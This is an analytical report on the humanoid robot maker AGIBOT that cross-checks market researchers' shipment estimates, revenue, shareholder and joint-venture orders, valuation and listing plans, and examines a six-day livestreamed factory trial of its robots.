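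IDC's average prices also seem inconsistent. Koetsier reports an average of just under $30,000 a robot in the first half of 2026, down from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025. But CGTN gives IDC's figure for 2025 robot revenue as about $440 million, which works out at $24,000 a robot. For all three figures to be right, the average must have fallen to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then risen by half. Shipments of many cheap small robots in late 2025 could explain the discrepancy, but so could a revision of IDC's data.

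The industry bodies' totals are much harder to reconcile with the others. Counterpoint ranks Galbot third, with just over 1,100 robots, UBTECH fourth, with about 970, and Leju fifth, with 650. Together with AGIBOT and Unitree, they account for about 19,400 by its count. Unless Counterpoint's ranking is badly wrong, a total of 40,000 would require at least 32 more companies to have each shipped as many robots as Leju, and even 30,000 would require at least 17. Counterpoint estimates that all makers outside the top five shipped about 3,000 robots combined.

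The industry bodies are probably counting something else, such as orders, production or small educational robots. Liao cautions that Zhang's group didn't disclose how it counted, and that its figure isn't comparable with the 14,400 that a separate report in March gave for China's shipments in all of 2025. Much of the apparent increase between the two figures, more than fivefold on an annual basis, may come from the change of method.

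All three research firms put AGIBOT first in 2026, but this time the ranking depends on whether wheeled robots are counted. The wheeled G series made up 30% of the company's output over the winter. If it also made up 30% of shipments, AGIBOT shipped about 6,800 other robots by Counterpoint's count, slightly fewer than Unitree's 7,000. The two companies tie at 5,900 by Smart Analytics Global's count. Only IDC's figures leave AGIBOT clearly ahead without its wheeled robots, by about 6,000 to 5,000, and IDC's figure for Unitree is the lowest of the three.

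The firms also classify the robots' uses differently. Smart Analytics Global counts over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, while Counterpoint puts over 60% in entertainment, research and data production. Both figures can be right only if Smart Analytics Global counts robots rented out for stage shows as commercial.

### Robots made in China and robots sold there

Reports of China's share of humanoid robot shipments range from 78% to 97%, mainly because some count robots made by Chinese companies and others count robots delivered to customers in China. Koetsier's account of IDC's data gives both figures: Chinese makers shipped 95% of the world's humanoids, and Chinese customers received about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is less clear. It cites the same data but says China "shipped" more than 19,000 robots, which suggests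 they were made there.

Smart Analytics Global also counts makers and customers separately. It estimates that Chinese makers produced over 97% of the robots shipped and that over 85% went to Chinese customers. Its estimate for makers is close to IDC's, while its estimate for customers is somewhat higher. Xinhua's statement that China accounted for over 97% of shipments is true only of makers.

The gap between the two shares gives a minimum for exports. IDC's figures imply that at least 17% of the world's humanoids, or about 4,300, were Chinese robots shipped to customers abroad. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply a minimum of about 12%, or 2,300. Foreign demand is one of the less certain parts of these estimates, perhaps because it is harder to track from China.

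Gasgoo reports, citing IDC data, that AGIBOT had over 45% of the Chinese market, but this figure may also come from confusing the two shares. Roughly 19,000 robots were sold in China, and 45% of that is about 8,600, which is AGIBOT's worldwide total. It seems more likely that someone divided AGIBOT's worldwide shipments by Chinese sales than that AGIBOT sold almost nothing abroad. If so, its share of the Chinese market is below 45%.

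### Comparing shipments with AGIBOT's output

AGIBOT's production dates provide a rough check on the shipment estimates. At the winter's average of 45 robots a day, the company had built about 6,050 by the end of 2025. By 30 June, two days after its 15,000th, it had built about 15,100, so its output for the half-year was about 9,050. If it was still building only 12 a day in December, its 2025 average, it built more of the winter's robots after New Year, and the half-year figure rises to about 9,800.

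All the shipment estimates are reasonably close to an output of 9,050 robots. Smart Analytics Global's 8,400 is 93% of that output, and IDC's 8,600 is 95%. Both shares are believable, since Unitree shipped 96% of the humanoids it built in 2025, according to its prospectus. Counterpoint's 9,700 is 107%, which is possible only if AGIBOT also shipped several hundred robots from stock or built more than 9,050.

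Counterpoint's figure looks less plausible when added to Omdia's 5,168 for 2025. Together they give about 14,870 robots shipped in 18 months, out of the roughly 15,100 that AGIBOT had ever built. That leaves fewer than 250 for everything else, including robots shipped in 2024, unsold stock and the ones AGIBOT uses itself. AGIBOT built around 950 robots in 2024 and had presumably shipped some of them. IDC's figures for the two periods add up to 13,800, which leaves a more realistic 1,300. Counterpoint's estimate may be too high, or it may include robots that AGIBOT sent to its own sites.

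Agreement between shipment estimates and AGIBOT's output would be good evidence if the researchers had counted independently, but it is weak evidence if they started from the company's figures. For example, if AGIBOT told every research firm that it had shipped 9,000 robots, their estimates would cluster around 9,000 whether or not that was true. If the researchers based their estimates on AGIBOT's production announcements, comparing those estimates with production would be circular.

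There are signs that the research firms rely on AGIBOT's own numbers. Their estimates agree most closely for AGIBOT, which announces its numbers more often than the other companies do. For 2025, Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint put total shipments at 13,000 to 18,000, but all put AGIBOT's at about 5,000 to 5,200. In 2026, the highest estimate for AGIBOT was 15% above the lowest, compared with 40% for Unitree.

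Parts of Counterpoint's release also read like AGIBOT's publicity. It describes the company as "a key disruptive enabler" of large-scale deployment, and its three series as developing "in a balanced manner". But by AGIBOT's own figures, the A series made up only 8% of the winter's output and the X series 63%. AGIBOT (2026) published its own release about the ranking on the same day as Counterpoint's.

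Market researchers can estimate a company's shipments fairly accurately before the company publishes its own figures. On 20 August, Counterpoint estimated UBTECH's share of shipments at 4.4%, or about 970 robots. By 1 September, UBTECH had reported half-year sales of 921 full-size humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Counterpoint's estimate was about 5% too high, or less if it included smaller models. For 2025, Omdia had estimated about 1,000 robots for UBTECH, and the company reported 1,079.

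Omdia's estimate was 7% too low for UBTECH, which was already a listed company that had to publish accounts, and 24% too low for Unitree, which had not disclosed its 2025 sales. AGIBOT is in between, with many announcements but no audited accounts yet. The estimates make it very likely that most of AGIBOT's robots leave the factory, because a company would have trouble hiding thousands of unsold robots from suppliers and rivals. But they can't establish whether the half-year figure was 8,000 or 9,700.

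### Forecasts

Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have mostly been too low so far. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* also projected 38,000 for 2030. Omdia later counted more than 10,000 shipments in 2025, two years early. Even on the lowest estimate for the first half of 2026, shipments will pass 38,000 this year if the second half matches the first.

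Some newer forecasts may also prove too low. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to more than double to around 28,000 in 2026. By IDC's count, Chinese customers had received over 19,000 by the end of that month. Counterpoint earlier forecast that over 100,000 humanoids would have been installed worldwide by 2027. It now estimates 16,000 for 2025 and over 50,000 for 2026, so the total could reach 100,000 even if fewer are installed in 2027 than in 2026.

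Counterpoint forecasts 50,000 shipments in 2026, which would require about 28,000 in the second half, 27% more than in the first. Smart Analytics Global counted fewer robots in the first half but forecasts close to 60,000 for the year. That would require about 41,000 in the second half, more than twice as many as in the first. AGIBOT's output grew by only about 5% from spring to summer, so most of that increase would have to come from other makers.

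Whether shipments reach Smart Analytics Global's forecast could again depend on which robots researchers count as humanoids. If they include PrimeBOT's first 10,000 consumer robots, those alone could supply a quarter of the shipments still needed.

Counterpoint reports that UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids of all kinds in the first six months, so it would have to sell more than four times as many in the next six to reach that target.

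Forecasts for 2030 and beyond are much larger and change quickly. *From Task Execution to Value Creation*, an IDC article from April 2026, forecast over 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. By September, IDC had raised this to over 750,000, according to TechNode. Shipments would have to more than double every year from IDC's 2025 count of 18,000 to reach the higher figure. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 by 2030 and doesn't expect general-purpose household robots to reach a mass market within five years. Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million a year by 2035, which AGIBOT quoted in its January release, requires average growth of about 70% a year for a decade.

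These forecasts are weak evidence about AGIBOT. IDC's rose by almost half in five months, and a firm whose forecast was far too low in 2024 may now be overcorrecting. Growth in 2025 also depended heavily on manufacturers' willingness to build robots. Smart Analytics Global called it "largely supply-driven", with help from investors and government policy. Smart Analytics Global expects companies to face pressure to merge from 2027, especially those that expanded capacity before they had proof of demand.

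Industry's share of humanoid installations has so far been well below what Counterpoint forecast for 2027. The firm predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed that year. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18%, or about 4,000 robots worldwide.

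## What accounts and orders show about the buyers

Shipment totals count a robot that works on a tablet production line the same as one that dances at a shop opening. Counterpoint also breaks down its count for the first half of 2026 by use, as Yang (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Entertainment, research, education and data collection together accounted for over 60% of the humanoids shipped worldwide. Guiding visitors and retail accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%.

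Manufacturing and logistics had gained share, while entertainment, research and data collection had lost it. The mix is shifting towards ordinary work, though from a low starting point. The categories also overlap. Counterpoint describes shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, as important places to collect training data, so a robot that fetches medicine may have been bought partly for research.

AGIBOT doesn't publish a split, but Counterpoint's percentages limit how many of its robots can be in factories. Across all makers, they work out to about 2,900 robots in manufacturing and 1,100 in logistics. UBTECH shipped about 970 robots, mostly to car and electronics manufacturers, which leaves roughly 3,000 for everyone else. If the wheeled G series made up 30% of AGIBOT's shipments, as it did of its winter output, AGIBOT shipped about 2,900 of them. Those could all be in factories and warehouses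 only if almost no company besides AGIBOT and UBTECH had sold humanoids there, and Galbot sells to both. Many of AGIBOT's so-called factory robots must therefore have gone elsewhere, probably to record training data.

AGIBOT's own forecast implies an even smaller number. At its summer rate, the company will have built about 25,600 robots by the end of 2026. It expected to deliver about 1,000 to industry and commercial services by then, or about 4% of the total. Counterpoint's figures suggest more. If AGIBOT's share of shipments to manufacturing and logistics matched its 43% share of all shipments, it would have shipped 1,700 robots to those sectors in six months. AGIBOT may sell less to industry than its rivals do, or Counterpoint may count robots that factories bought for trials, which AGIBOT left out of its forecast.

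### Rental companies and data-collection centres

Rental companies buy dancing robots and rent them to event organisers, who have little reason to buy one for a single weekend. Counterpoint reports that AGIBOT's X series is widely used in China's entertainment rental market. AGIBOT's own rental business, Qingtianzu, started in December 2025. Securities Times' *连融两轮，智元最新估值逾600亿元！* calls Qingtianzu a subsidiary and reports that it completed its seventh funding round in November 2026, worth several hundred million yuan.

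Rental companies' demand for robots is real, but it can stop suddenly. A company that pays 200,000 yuan for a robot and charges 2,000 yuan a day would recover the price after 100 paid days, before staff and transport costs. Once it owns enough robots to cover its bookings, it stops buying, even if every robot stays busy. Apart from replacements, sales to rental companies therefore depend on growth in the number of events.

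AGIBOT's reported revenue depends partly on whether it controls the rental company, Qingtianzu. If it does, accounting rules cancel out sales between the two, and only the rent from outside customers counts as revenue. If new investors have reduced AGIBOT's stake enough to end its control, every robot Qingtianzu buys from AGIBOT counts as a sale.

Data-collection centres, which sell their recordings to companies that train models, are the other large source of demand outside ordinary work. Leju has placed its robots in such centres across China. AGIBOT also has a data business, Mifeng, which announced its third funding round of the year in August. Like a rental company, a centre buys most of its robots when it opens.

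### Revenue

AGIBOT's revenue has grown roughly in line with its shipments since 2025. Deng told a partner conference in April that revenue was 60 million yuan in 2024 and 1.05 billion in 2025, according to Gasgoo. Peng said in a talk that revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

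| Period | Revenue (yuan) | Robots shipped | Revenue per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 million | – | – |
| 2025 | 1.05 billion | about 5,200 | about 200,000 |
| January–June 2026 | nearly 2 billion | 8,400–9,700 | 205,000–240,000 |

The shipments in the table are researchers' estimates. AGIBOT told Global Times that it had shipped 9,700 robots in the half-year, but it cited Counterpoint for the number, so its statement doesn't independently confirm the figure. It's odd that AGIBOT relied on an outside estimate, since a company knows how many robots it has shipped.

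AGIBOT built about 950 robots in 2024, but its revenue that year would have paid for fewer than 120 at the A2's launch price. It must have sold most of them later or much more cheaply, or kept them for its own use. The gap is much smaller in 2025 and 2026, and revenue in those years is good evidence that customers paid for a large share of the robots.

Buyers seem to have paid less than the published prices. The directory Humanoid.Guide lists the X2 at $34,000, or about 227,000 yuan. If the X series sold at that price and made up 63% of shipments, as it did of winter output, the larger A- and G-series robots would have brought in only 170,000 to 260,000 yuan each on average in 2026. That is at most about half the A2's launch price, and less than a third of the $135,000 the directory lists for a G2 Max. AGIBOT may give large discounts, or the X2 may be cheaper in China. Robots that customers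 rent or haven't yet accepted would also lower the average, because they count as shipped before they bring in their full price.

Revenue per humanoid shipped is only a rough guide to what a customer pays, because AGIBOT's revenue also includes software and four-legged and cleaning robots, which raises the average.

The largest uncertainty is whether Peng's figure includes revenue from Swancor, the materials maker that AGIBOT took over in 2025. A company that controls another normally includes all of the other company's revenue in its own accounts. Swancor reported revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan in 2024. If Peng's figure includes Swancor and its materials business has stayed the same size, about 750 million of the 2 billion yuan came from resins and other materials. Robots would then have brought in about 1.25 billion, or 130,000 to 150,000 yuan each.

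Neither Gasgoo nor Global Times specifies whether the figure includes Swancor. Peng probably left Swancor out, because AGIBOT presented the figure as a sign of its progress with robots, and revenue per robot is close to that of 2025 if Swancor is excluded. If Swancor is included, revenue per robot fell by a third, which is also believable given how many small X2s the company has been building.

AGIBOT hasn't disclosed a profit or a loss. Unitree has to publish its results because it joined the Shanghai stock market in the summer of 2026. In the first nine months of the year, it had revenue of 1.817 billion yuan, up 56%, and a net profit of 387 million, or 21% of revenue. Listed Chinese companies can publish quarterly results like these without an audit. About 1.15 billion of the revenue came in the first half, when AGIBOT took in roughly 70% more. Unitree has shown that a company can make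 money from humanoids and robot dogs, mostly by selling them to laboratories and schools, but it's unclear whether AGIBOT can too.

AGIBOT claims orders and demand worth far more than its revenue. The day after the June ceremony, DoNews' *量产1.5万台背后，智元的A股“朋友圈”浮出水面* reported, citing Yao Maoqing, that annual orders and demand exceeded 100,000 robots. At 205,000 yuan each, 100,000 robots would bring in over 20 billion yuan, ten times AGIBOT's first-half revenue and twice Deng's 2027 target of 10 billion. AGIBOT would presumably have set a higher target if customers had signed firm orders on that scale. The number probably includes customers' expressions of interest and AGIBOT's own estimates of demand.

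At early 2026's revenue per robot, meeting Deng's target would take 42,000 to 49,000 robots in 2027, at least twice the summer's annualized rate. He also wants revenue to pass 100 billion yuan by 2030.

### Customers that own part of AGIBOT

Longcheer, which received the 15,000th robot and is AGIBOT's best-known factory customer, is also an AGIBOT shareholder. Securities Times lists it among the industrial companies that joined a funding round led by Tencent in March 2025, more than a year before the ceremony. Longcheer therefore gains if AGIBOT's value rises, and a well-publicised order can help raise that value.

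Several other shareholders could use robots in their own businesses. SAIC and BYD make cars, JD.com runs warehouses, and Wolong Electric, which joined the same round as Longcheer, makes motors. The car dealer Yongda and the medical equipment maker Yuwell joined in the latest round. An order from any of them would be a related-party order in the broad sense, though stock exchanges usually apply stricter tests based on the size of the stake or on control.

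Such orders have an ordinary explanation. A factory that tries an unproven robot has to let the maker's engineers onto its production line, share details of its process and put up with stoppages. Few companies would do that for a supplier they had no stake in, but a shareholder benefits even from a failed trial because the maker learns from it. Many technologies find their first users this way, and the robots at Longcheer may be just as productive as they would be at an independent company.

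A shareholder's order is weaker evidence of demand than an outside company's, because a shareholder may accept a price or performance that others wouldn't. The best evidence would be repeat orders, especially from companies that own no shares. Longcheer's results in its tablet factory also matter more than its order.

### Orders from joint ventures

The more serious criticism concerns data-collection centres. Bai (2026), in *智元是时候看回启元了*, describes a common industry arrangement in which a robot maker and a local government investment company set up a joint venture, with the maker holding a small stake. The joint venture buys robots from the maker and uses them to record training data, some of which the maker then buys.

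Two of AGIBOT's contracts fit this description at least in part:

| | Zhuhai | Hubei |
|---|---|---|
| Date of tender result | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Value | 12.7 million yuan | 31.0 million yuan |
| AGIBOT's stake in the buyer | 30% | 15% |
| Purpose | data collection and shows | data collection |

AGIBOT owns 30% of the Zhuhai buyer, and a local holding company that is also an AGIBOT shareholder owns another 40%, so together they own 70%. The Zhuhai figures come from DoNews' *当机器人开始说“真话”，智元们调整叙述逻辑* (2026), which cites the business magazine *Caijing*.

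The Hubei centre has over a hundred robots in mock supermarkets, restaurants and factories. In January 2026, four months after the tender, it agreed to sell AGIBOT several thousand hours of recordings of tasks such as picking up cups and plates. According to Bai, AGIBOT pays several hundred yuan an hour. That is normal or even low for usable data from real robots, which the article says sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The same article criticises AGIBOT's price as above the industry average, but it looks high only compared with data that people record without a robot, which costs at most 200 yuan an hour.

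The payments for data are also small compared with the order for robots. At 500 yuan an hour, 5,000 hours would cost AGIBOT 2.5 million yuan, or 8% of the 31 million. Even 9,000 hours at 900 yuan would come to only about a quarter. Through its 15% stake, AGIBOT may also have supplied about 4.7 million yuan of the buyer's money. On the middle estimate, over three-quarters of the price came from other investors, so this is a real sale, though partly funded by the seller.

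Demand for the data is uncertain. A hundred robots that each record eight usable hours a day would take just over six days to produce the 5,000 hours in AGIBOT's purchase, and the centre may have no other large customers. Usable data may accumulate far more slowly, since operators make mistakes and have to reset each scene, but the centre still needs many more buyers to earn back what it spent on robots. Without them, other local governments will have little reason to build new centres, and this source of robot orders will shrink.

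In September 2026, Shao Tianlan, who founded the industrial robotics company Mech-Mind, accused well-known, highly valued companies in Beijing and Shanghai of using data centres and deals with local governments, investors and suppliers to create false and unsustainable revenue. DoNews reports that he named Galbot in the comments under his post, and that Galbot declined to join a "war of words". Shao had just listed his own company on the stock market and competes with these firms for investors. But Liu Yang, a co-founder of the robotics company Yuanli Wuxian, had made a similar criticism in March, saying that many of the "commercial orders" of 2025 were really purchases for display or data collection.

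Jin Ge, chief executive of the robotics company Lingyu, told Bai that most data centres are in use. He compared the arrangement to contract farming, in which a food company promises to buy the crop before the farmer plants it. The comparison is fair as long as the maker needs the data. AGIBOT does train its own models, and it can sell data to others through Mifeng. But the comparison is weaker if the maker earns most of its money by selling robots to the data centres, because food companies don't usually earn most of theirs by selling equipment to farmers.

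Related orders are unlikely to account for most of AGIBOT's revenue. The Zhuhai and Hubei contracts total 43.7 million yuan, about 4% of its 2025 revenue. Bai reports that *Caijing* found AGIBOT had won more than ten projects with direct or indirect state backing, several of them worth over 10 million yuan. Fifteen projects of the same average size as the Zhuhai and Hubei contracts would be worth about 330 million yuan, almost a third of 2025 revenue. That figure probably overstates related orders, because some of the projects are smaller, they may not all date from one year, and AGIBOT may not own part of every buyer.

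### Public money and the risk of a bubble

Public bodies support AGIBOT as customers and investors. A national fund for the AI industry joined its latest funding round, and Caixin's *机器人公司智元称启动赴港上市流程 数十家机器人公司排队港股* (2026) lists a Shanghai fund for embodied AI among the earlier shareholders. Local governments may value the new industry they get for their money more than the robots' output. Their joint ventures can work much like a subsidy, because the public investor pays for robots that no private company has yet found a use for.

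AGIBOT's rivals also rely on this money. In November 2025 UBTECH won data-centre projects worth 264 million yuan in Guangxi and elsewhere, and another worth 143 million yuan in Jiujiang. Both awards were far larger than AGIBOT's two known contracts. Because several makers sell to the same kind of customer, a cut in public spending would hurt the whole industry.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble that same month, saying that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids and that the market risked filling up with very similar products. Investors kept putting money in at first. Embodied AI companies raised 31.3 billion yuan in August 2026 alone, before the monthly total fell to 15.2 billion in September and 10.1 billion in October, according to figures from the database IT Juzi cited by Securities Times.

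Regulators also seem to have become more cautious. Bai reports that they have informally asked some humanoid makers, including AGIBOT, to delay their listings until the companies can show lasting revenue, shrinking losses or outstanding technology. In September, DoNews said news of a similar tightening was circulating among investment bankers. If the reports are accurate, officials share some of Shao's doubts about where the industry's revenue comes from.

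Foreign customers are mostly outside these arrangements, so exports are better evidence of independent demand. Exports have risen from under 10% of AGIBOT's revenue to nearly 20%. Some foreign buyers may still have ties to the company, since LG Electronics of South Korea and the Thai conglomerate CP Group have both invested in it. The proposed American Security Robotics Act would bar US federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids. Its direct effect on AGIBOT would probably be small, but private American customers might take it as a warning.

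### The purchase of Swancor

In July 2025 AGIBOT moved to take over Swancor, a company already listed on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. A partnership tied to AGIBOT and its allies bought some shares directly from existing owners and offered to buy more from the public. They ended up with 63.62% of the company, for about 2.1 billion yuan according to Bai. DoNews reports that they borrowed close to the limit for loans of this kind.

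A company can sometimes reach the stock market without its own public offering by moving its business into a listed company it controls. This is called a backdoor listing. AGIBOT pledged that it had no plans to do this with Swancor for 36 months, which rules out that route until 2028.

AGIBOT and its allies bought their Swancor shares at a price that valued the whole company at about 3.3 billion yuan. By October 2026 Swancor's market value was around 50 billion, so their stake was worth about 32 billion on paper. That is more than half of what investors thought AGIBOT itself was worth at the end of the year. But they couldn't sell such a large stake at anything like the market price. Much of the rise also presumably reflects hopes for AGIBOT's robots, so valuing AGIBOT partly on its Swancor shares would count those hopes twice.

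### Valuation and the Hong Kong listing

AGIBOT's valuation has roughly quadrupled since 2025, when the company disclosed a value of 15 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo. By October 2026 it was close to completing a round of 1 to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026) put the value at over 60 billion yuan in December, after another round worth several billion.

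AGIBOT had announced no funding rounds for over a year before October, while its rivals were raising money easily. It then announced two in little more than a month. In April Deng had argued that private investors shouldn't simply copy the mood of the stock market. The company may have wanted cash before funding became scarcer, or needed it because its listing was running late.

Investors value AGIBOT at a far lower multiple of its sales than Unitree. Doubling AGIBOT's first-half revenue gives annual sales of about 4 billion yuan, so its 60 billion yuan valuation is 15 times sales. Unitree's market value was about 308 billion yuan in early December, or 127 times its annual sales at the pace of its first nine months. Part of the gap arises because Unitree's shares trade publicly and their price has swung widely, taking its market value from over 440 billion yuan on the first day to about 160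 billion at the low point. Unitree has also published its profits, while AGIBOT's investors may be allowing for losses or for revenue that won't last.

AGIBOT reportedly aimed for a valuation of HK$40–50 billion, or about 35 to 43 billion yuan, in its Hong Kong listing. Chan (2026), in *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market*, reported in July that the company had hired Citic Securities to arrange the listing, and one source also named China International Capital Corporation and Morgan Stanley. Private investors have since bought shares at valuations well above that range, so they will lose money on paper if the shares start trading within it.

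Some market sources had expected the listing as early as August. The new funding rules out a 2026 listing, because Hong Kong normally requires 120 days between a company's last private investment and its first day of trading. Counting from 1 December, when Chinese newspapers reported that the round was complete, trading could begin at the end of March 2027. In *消息称：智元完成新一轮数十亿元融资，估值超600亿元*, Zheng (2026) also expects a delay into 2027.

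AGIBOT hadn't disclosed a filing date by then, according to Phoenix's *智元完成数十亿元新一轮融资，最新估值超过600亿元* (2026). Its prospectus, once published, should show the company's profit or loss, its largest customers and how much it sells to its own shareholders and joint ventures.

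## What a six-day trial in a tablet factory showed

The most detailed public evidence of how well AGIBOT's robots work comes from Longcheer's plant in Nanchang. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight G2s there loaded tablets into test machines while AGIBOT streamed the work online. Eight robots are only about 0.05% of the 15,000 that AGIBOT had built by the end of that week, and Longcheer is an AGIBOT shareholder. Still, this was a working production line, and the trial produced enough numbers to check against each other.

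### Six months of preparation

The first G2s came to the plant in December 2025. Ye reports that the team first stress-tested how the robots loaded and unloaded machines and adapted them to factory conditions. The robots worked on a secondary line, where a mistake would presumably do less harm. In mid-March they joined the main line at one station, and by May eight robots covered the whole inspection section.

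In April AGIBOT streamed an eight-hour shift as a kind of rehearsal for the six-day trial. The robots completed 2,283 tasks, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). Shangguan News's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) gives the number of robots as two, while ITBear's *智元机器人6天工厂直播实录* (2026) gives it as four. Two seems more likely. AGIBOT's April release (2026) gives a cycle time of 19–20 seconds and a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour. At that speed one robot can complete at most 190 cycles an hour, so the line needed two robots to reach 310, and four would have been idle more than half the time.

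Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics unit, told Shangguan News that the team had found and fixed about 60 problems in the hundred or so days between 15 March and the June livestream. Some robots misread their sensors and bumped into each other. Changes in the surroundings caused positioning errors, and commands were lost because communication protocols didn't match. Zhang reports the same 60 problems but counts from the robots' arrival in December. The team found about four new problems a week by Li's dates, or two by Zhang's.

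Ziniu News's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) describes the same period, from 16 March, as 105 days of stable operation. The robots occasionally collide, so they aren't stable in the usual sense, but a pilot is meant to find such faults.

AGIBOT's April release gives 36 hours as the time for integration into the production line, but Yao Maoqing said in July that the first workstation took about four months to go live, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Both figures can be true if the 36 hours cover only the final installation on the main line. Four months is the safer estimate for a factory planning to use robots for a new job.

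### One work cycle

People still do the earlier stages of tablet production on this line, and the robots work at the final inspection, which has four tests. The multimedia test checks functions such as the display, and the audio test checks sound. A third test checks for stray radio signals outside the tablet's intended frequencies. The coupling test checks the antennas over a short-range radio link.

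*从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (Zhu, 2026), a *National Business Daily* article based on a visit on the first day, describes how the robots handle a tablet. A camera on the robot's gripper reads a QR code printed on the conveyor to find roughly where to reach, and the robot picks up the tablet. It then turns to a test machine, which has its own QR codes, and lines up the tablet with the slot.

The camera's resolution, only about 640 by 860 pixels, is too low to guide the last few millimetres, so the robot relies on force sensors for those. Zhang Long, who oversees manufacturing processes at Longcheer's robotics unit, told Zhu that this step uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trying actions and being scored on the results. The robot has learned how the forces should change as a tablet slides into place. If they don't change that way, it lifts the tablet out and puts it in again.

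Once the tablet is in, the robot signals the machine, which closes its door and runs the test. The machine reports the result, and the robot returns the tablet to the line, keeping good and defective ones apart, according to IT Home's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026). Workers collect the defective tablets.

The test machines therefore do the inspecting, and the robots load, unload and sort. Zhang's article describes the robots as "inspecting" the tablets, which makes the job sound harder than it was. A success rate of 99.99% means that the robots almost always moved tablets correctly, but it doesn't measure how well they can spot a defect.

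The QR codes compensate for the imprecision of the G2's base. Printed codes are cheap, but putting them up adds a little setup work.

### Output

AGIBOT's totals are available for three points in the trial. Gao (2026) reported the company's first-day log in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*. ITBear reported figures up to the fourth day, and AGIBOT (2026) published the final totals in its closing release.

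| Total up to | Hours | Tablets | Tasks | Claimed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 10.2 | 3,086 | – | 100% |
| 26 June | over 44 | 12,216 | 45,279 | 99.98% |
| 28 June | over 64 | 17,625 | 64,828 | 99.99% |

ITBear names no source for the middle row, so it deserves less trust than the others. But it fits them well, since it implies about 3,050 tablets a day, almost the same as the first day.

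AGIBOT doesn't define a "task", but it appears to mean one visit to one test machine, since the robots performed 3.7 tasks per tablet and there are four tests. The average may be below four because tablets that failed an early test skipped the later ones.

The line handled about 275 tablets an hour, or one every 13 seconds. If all eight robots worked for the full 64 hours, each handled about 34 tablets an hour. Each tablet needed several visits to test machines, so each robot completed about 127 tasks an hour, or one every 28 seconds.

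In April AGIBOT gave a cycle time of 19–20 seconds, so the robots in June took almost 50% longer. They may have been waiting for tablets. If two robots shared each test, they had to finish one tablet every 13 seconds together, so each robot had 26 seconds per tablet. A robot that needed 20 seconds would then have waited six seconds for the next tablet.

It's hard to tell how this compares with human workers. The Financial Daily reported in April that 310 tablets an hour matched the output of two human stations, or 155 each. At that rate, the robots in June were about 18% slower than people. The headline of Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026) also describes the robots as slower than workers, and as more expensive than robot arms. But if the conveyor limited the robots, people in the same place would have been no faster.

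### The communication failure

The press described only one fault in any detail, and it happened early in the livestream. According to Shangguan News, communication between a robot and a test machine broke down, and the machine didn't close its door when commanded. The test cycle stopped. A tablet that should have moved to the next station stayed put, another arrived, and the two ended up stacked, so a person had to separate them.

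The robot reported the fault, switched to another station by itself and went back when the machine was working again. This took about two minutes. Nine tablets would normally pass in that time, but the other stations kept running and the plant lost little output. The success rate fell from 100% to about 99.96% and then recovered slowly as the robots handled more tablets.

According to ITBear, Ai Wen, a project director at AGIBOT, gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the conveyor responded late to a robot that was acting as the main communication node for the others. Ai said the robot hadn't made a handling error. The robots handle and recover from faults in a way borrowed from self-driving cars, while the factory's equipment follows older rules of industrial automation.

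The distinction is useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem, but it shouldn't matter much to a customer, because a robot that can't work with the factory's machines is no use there, however good its grip. Li's list of earlier problems also includes lost commands, so the team apparently knew about this kind of fault but hadn't fully eliminated it.

### Conflicting accounts of the hours and the success rate

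Reports of how long the robots worked range from 64 hours to round-the-clock operation. Securities Times' *智元加速“部署态”规模化落地 开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖机器人作业直播* (2026) and Gao and Zhang both give the schedule as 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. each day, or 66 hours over six days. That is close to AGIBOT's closing total of just over 64 hours, which He Peicong (2026) also reported in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* for *Science and Technology Daily*.

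The Shanghai government's article describes "continuous 24/7" validation, which is almost certainly wrong. In six days of continuous work, or 144 hours, the robots would have handled nearly 40,000 tablets at the line's normal pace. The phrase may come from AGIBOT's April release, which advertises the system as able to run 24/7.

AGIBOT's announcement of the 15,000th robot mentions "approximately 100 cumulative hours" of factory livestreaming in late June, a figure that no obvious way of counting produces. Adding April's eight hours to the 64 gives only 72, and counting each robot separately gives 512. AGIBOT gave the figure as 64 again in a release a day later.

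The success rates differ partly because they measure different things. The 100% in Gao's article is for the first day only, while the 99.99% covers all six days. In the Shanghai government's article, 100% is the rate at which the robots told good tablets from bad ones. The test machines supply that result, so the robots could sort every tablet correctly and still have one get stuck.

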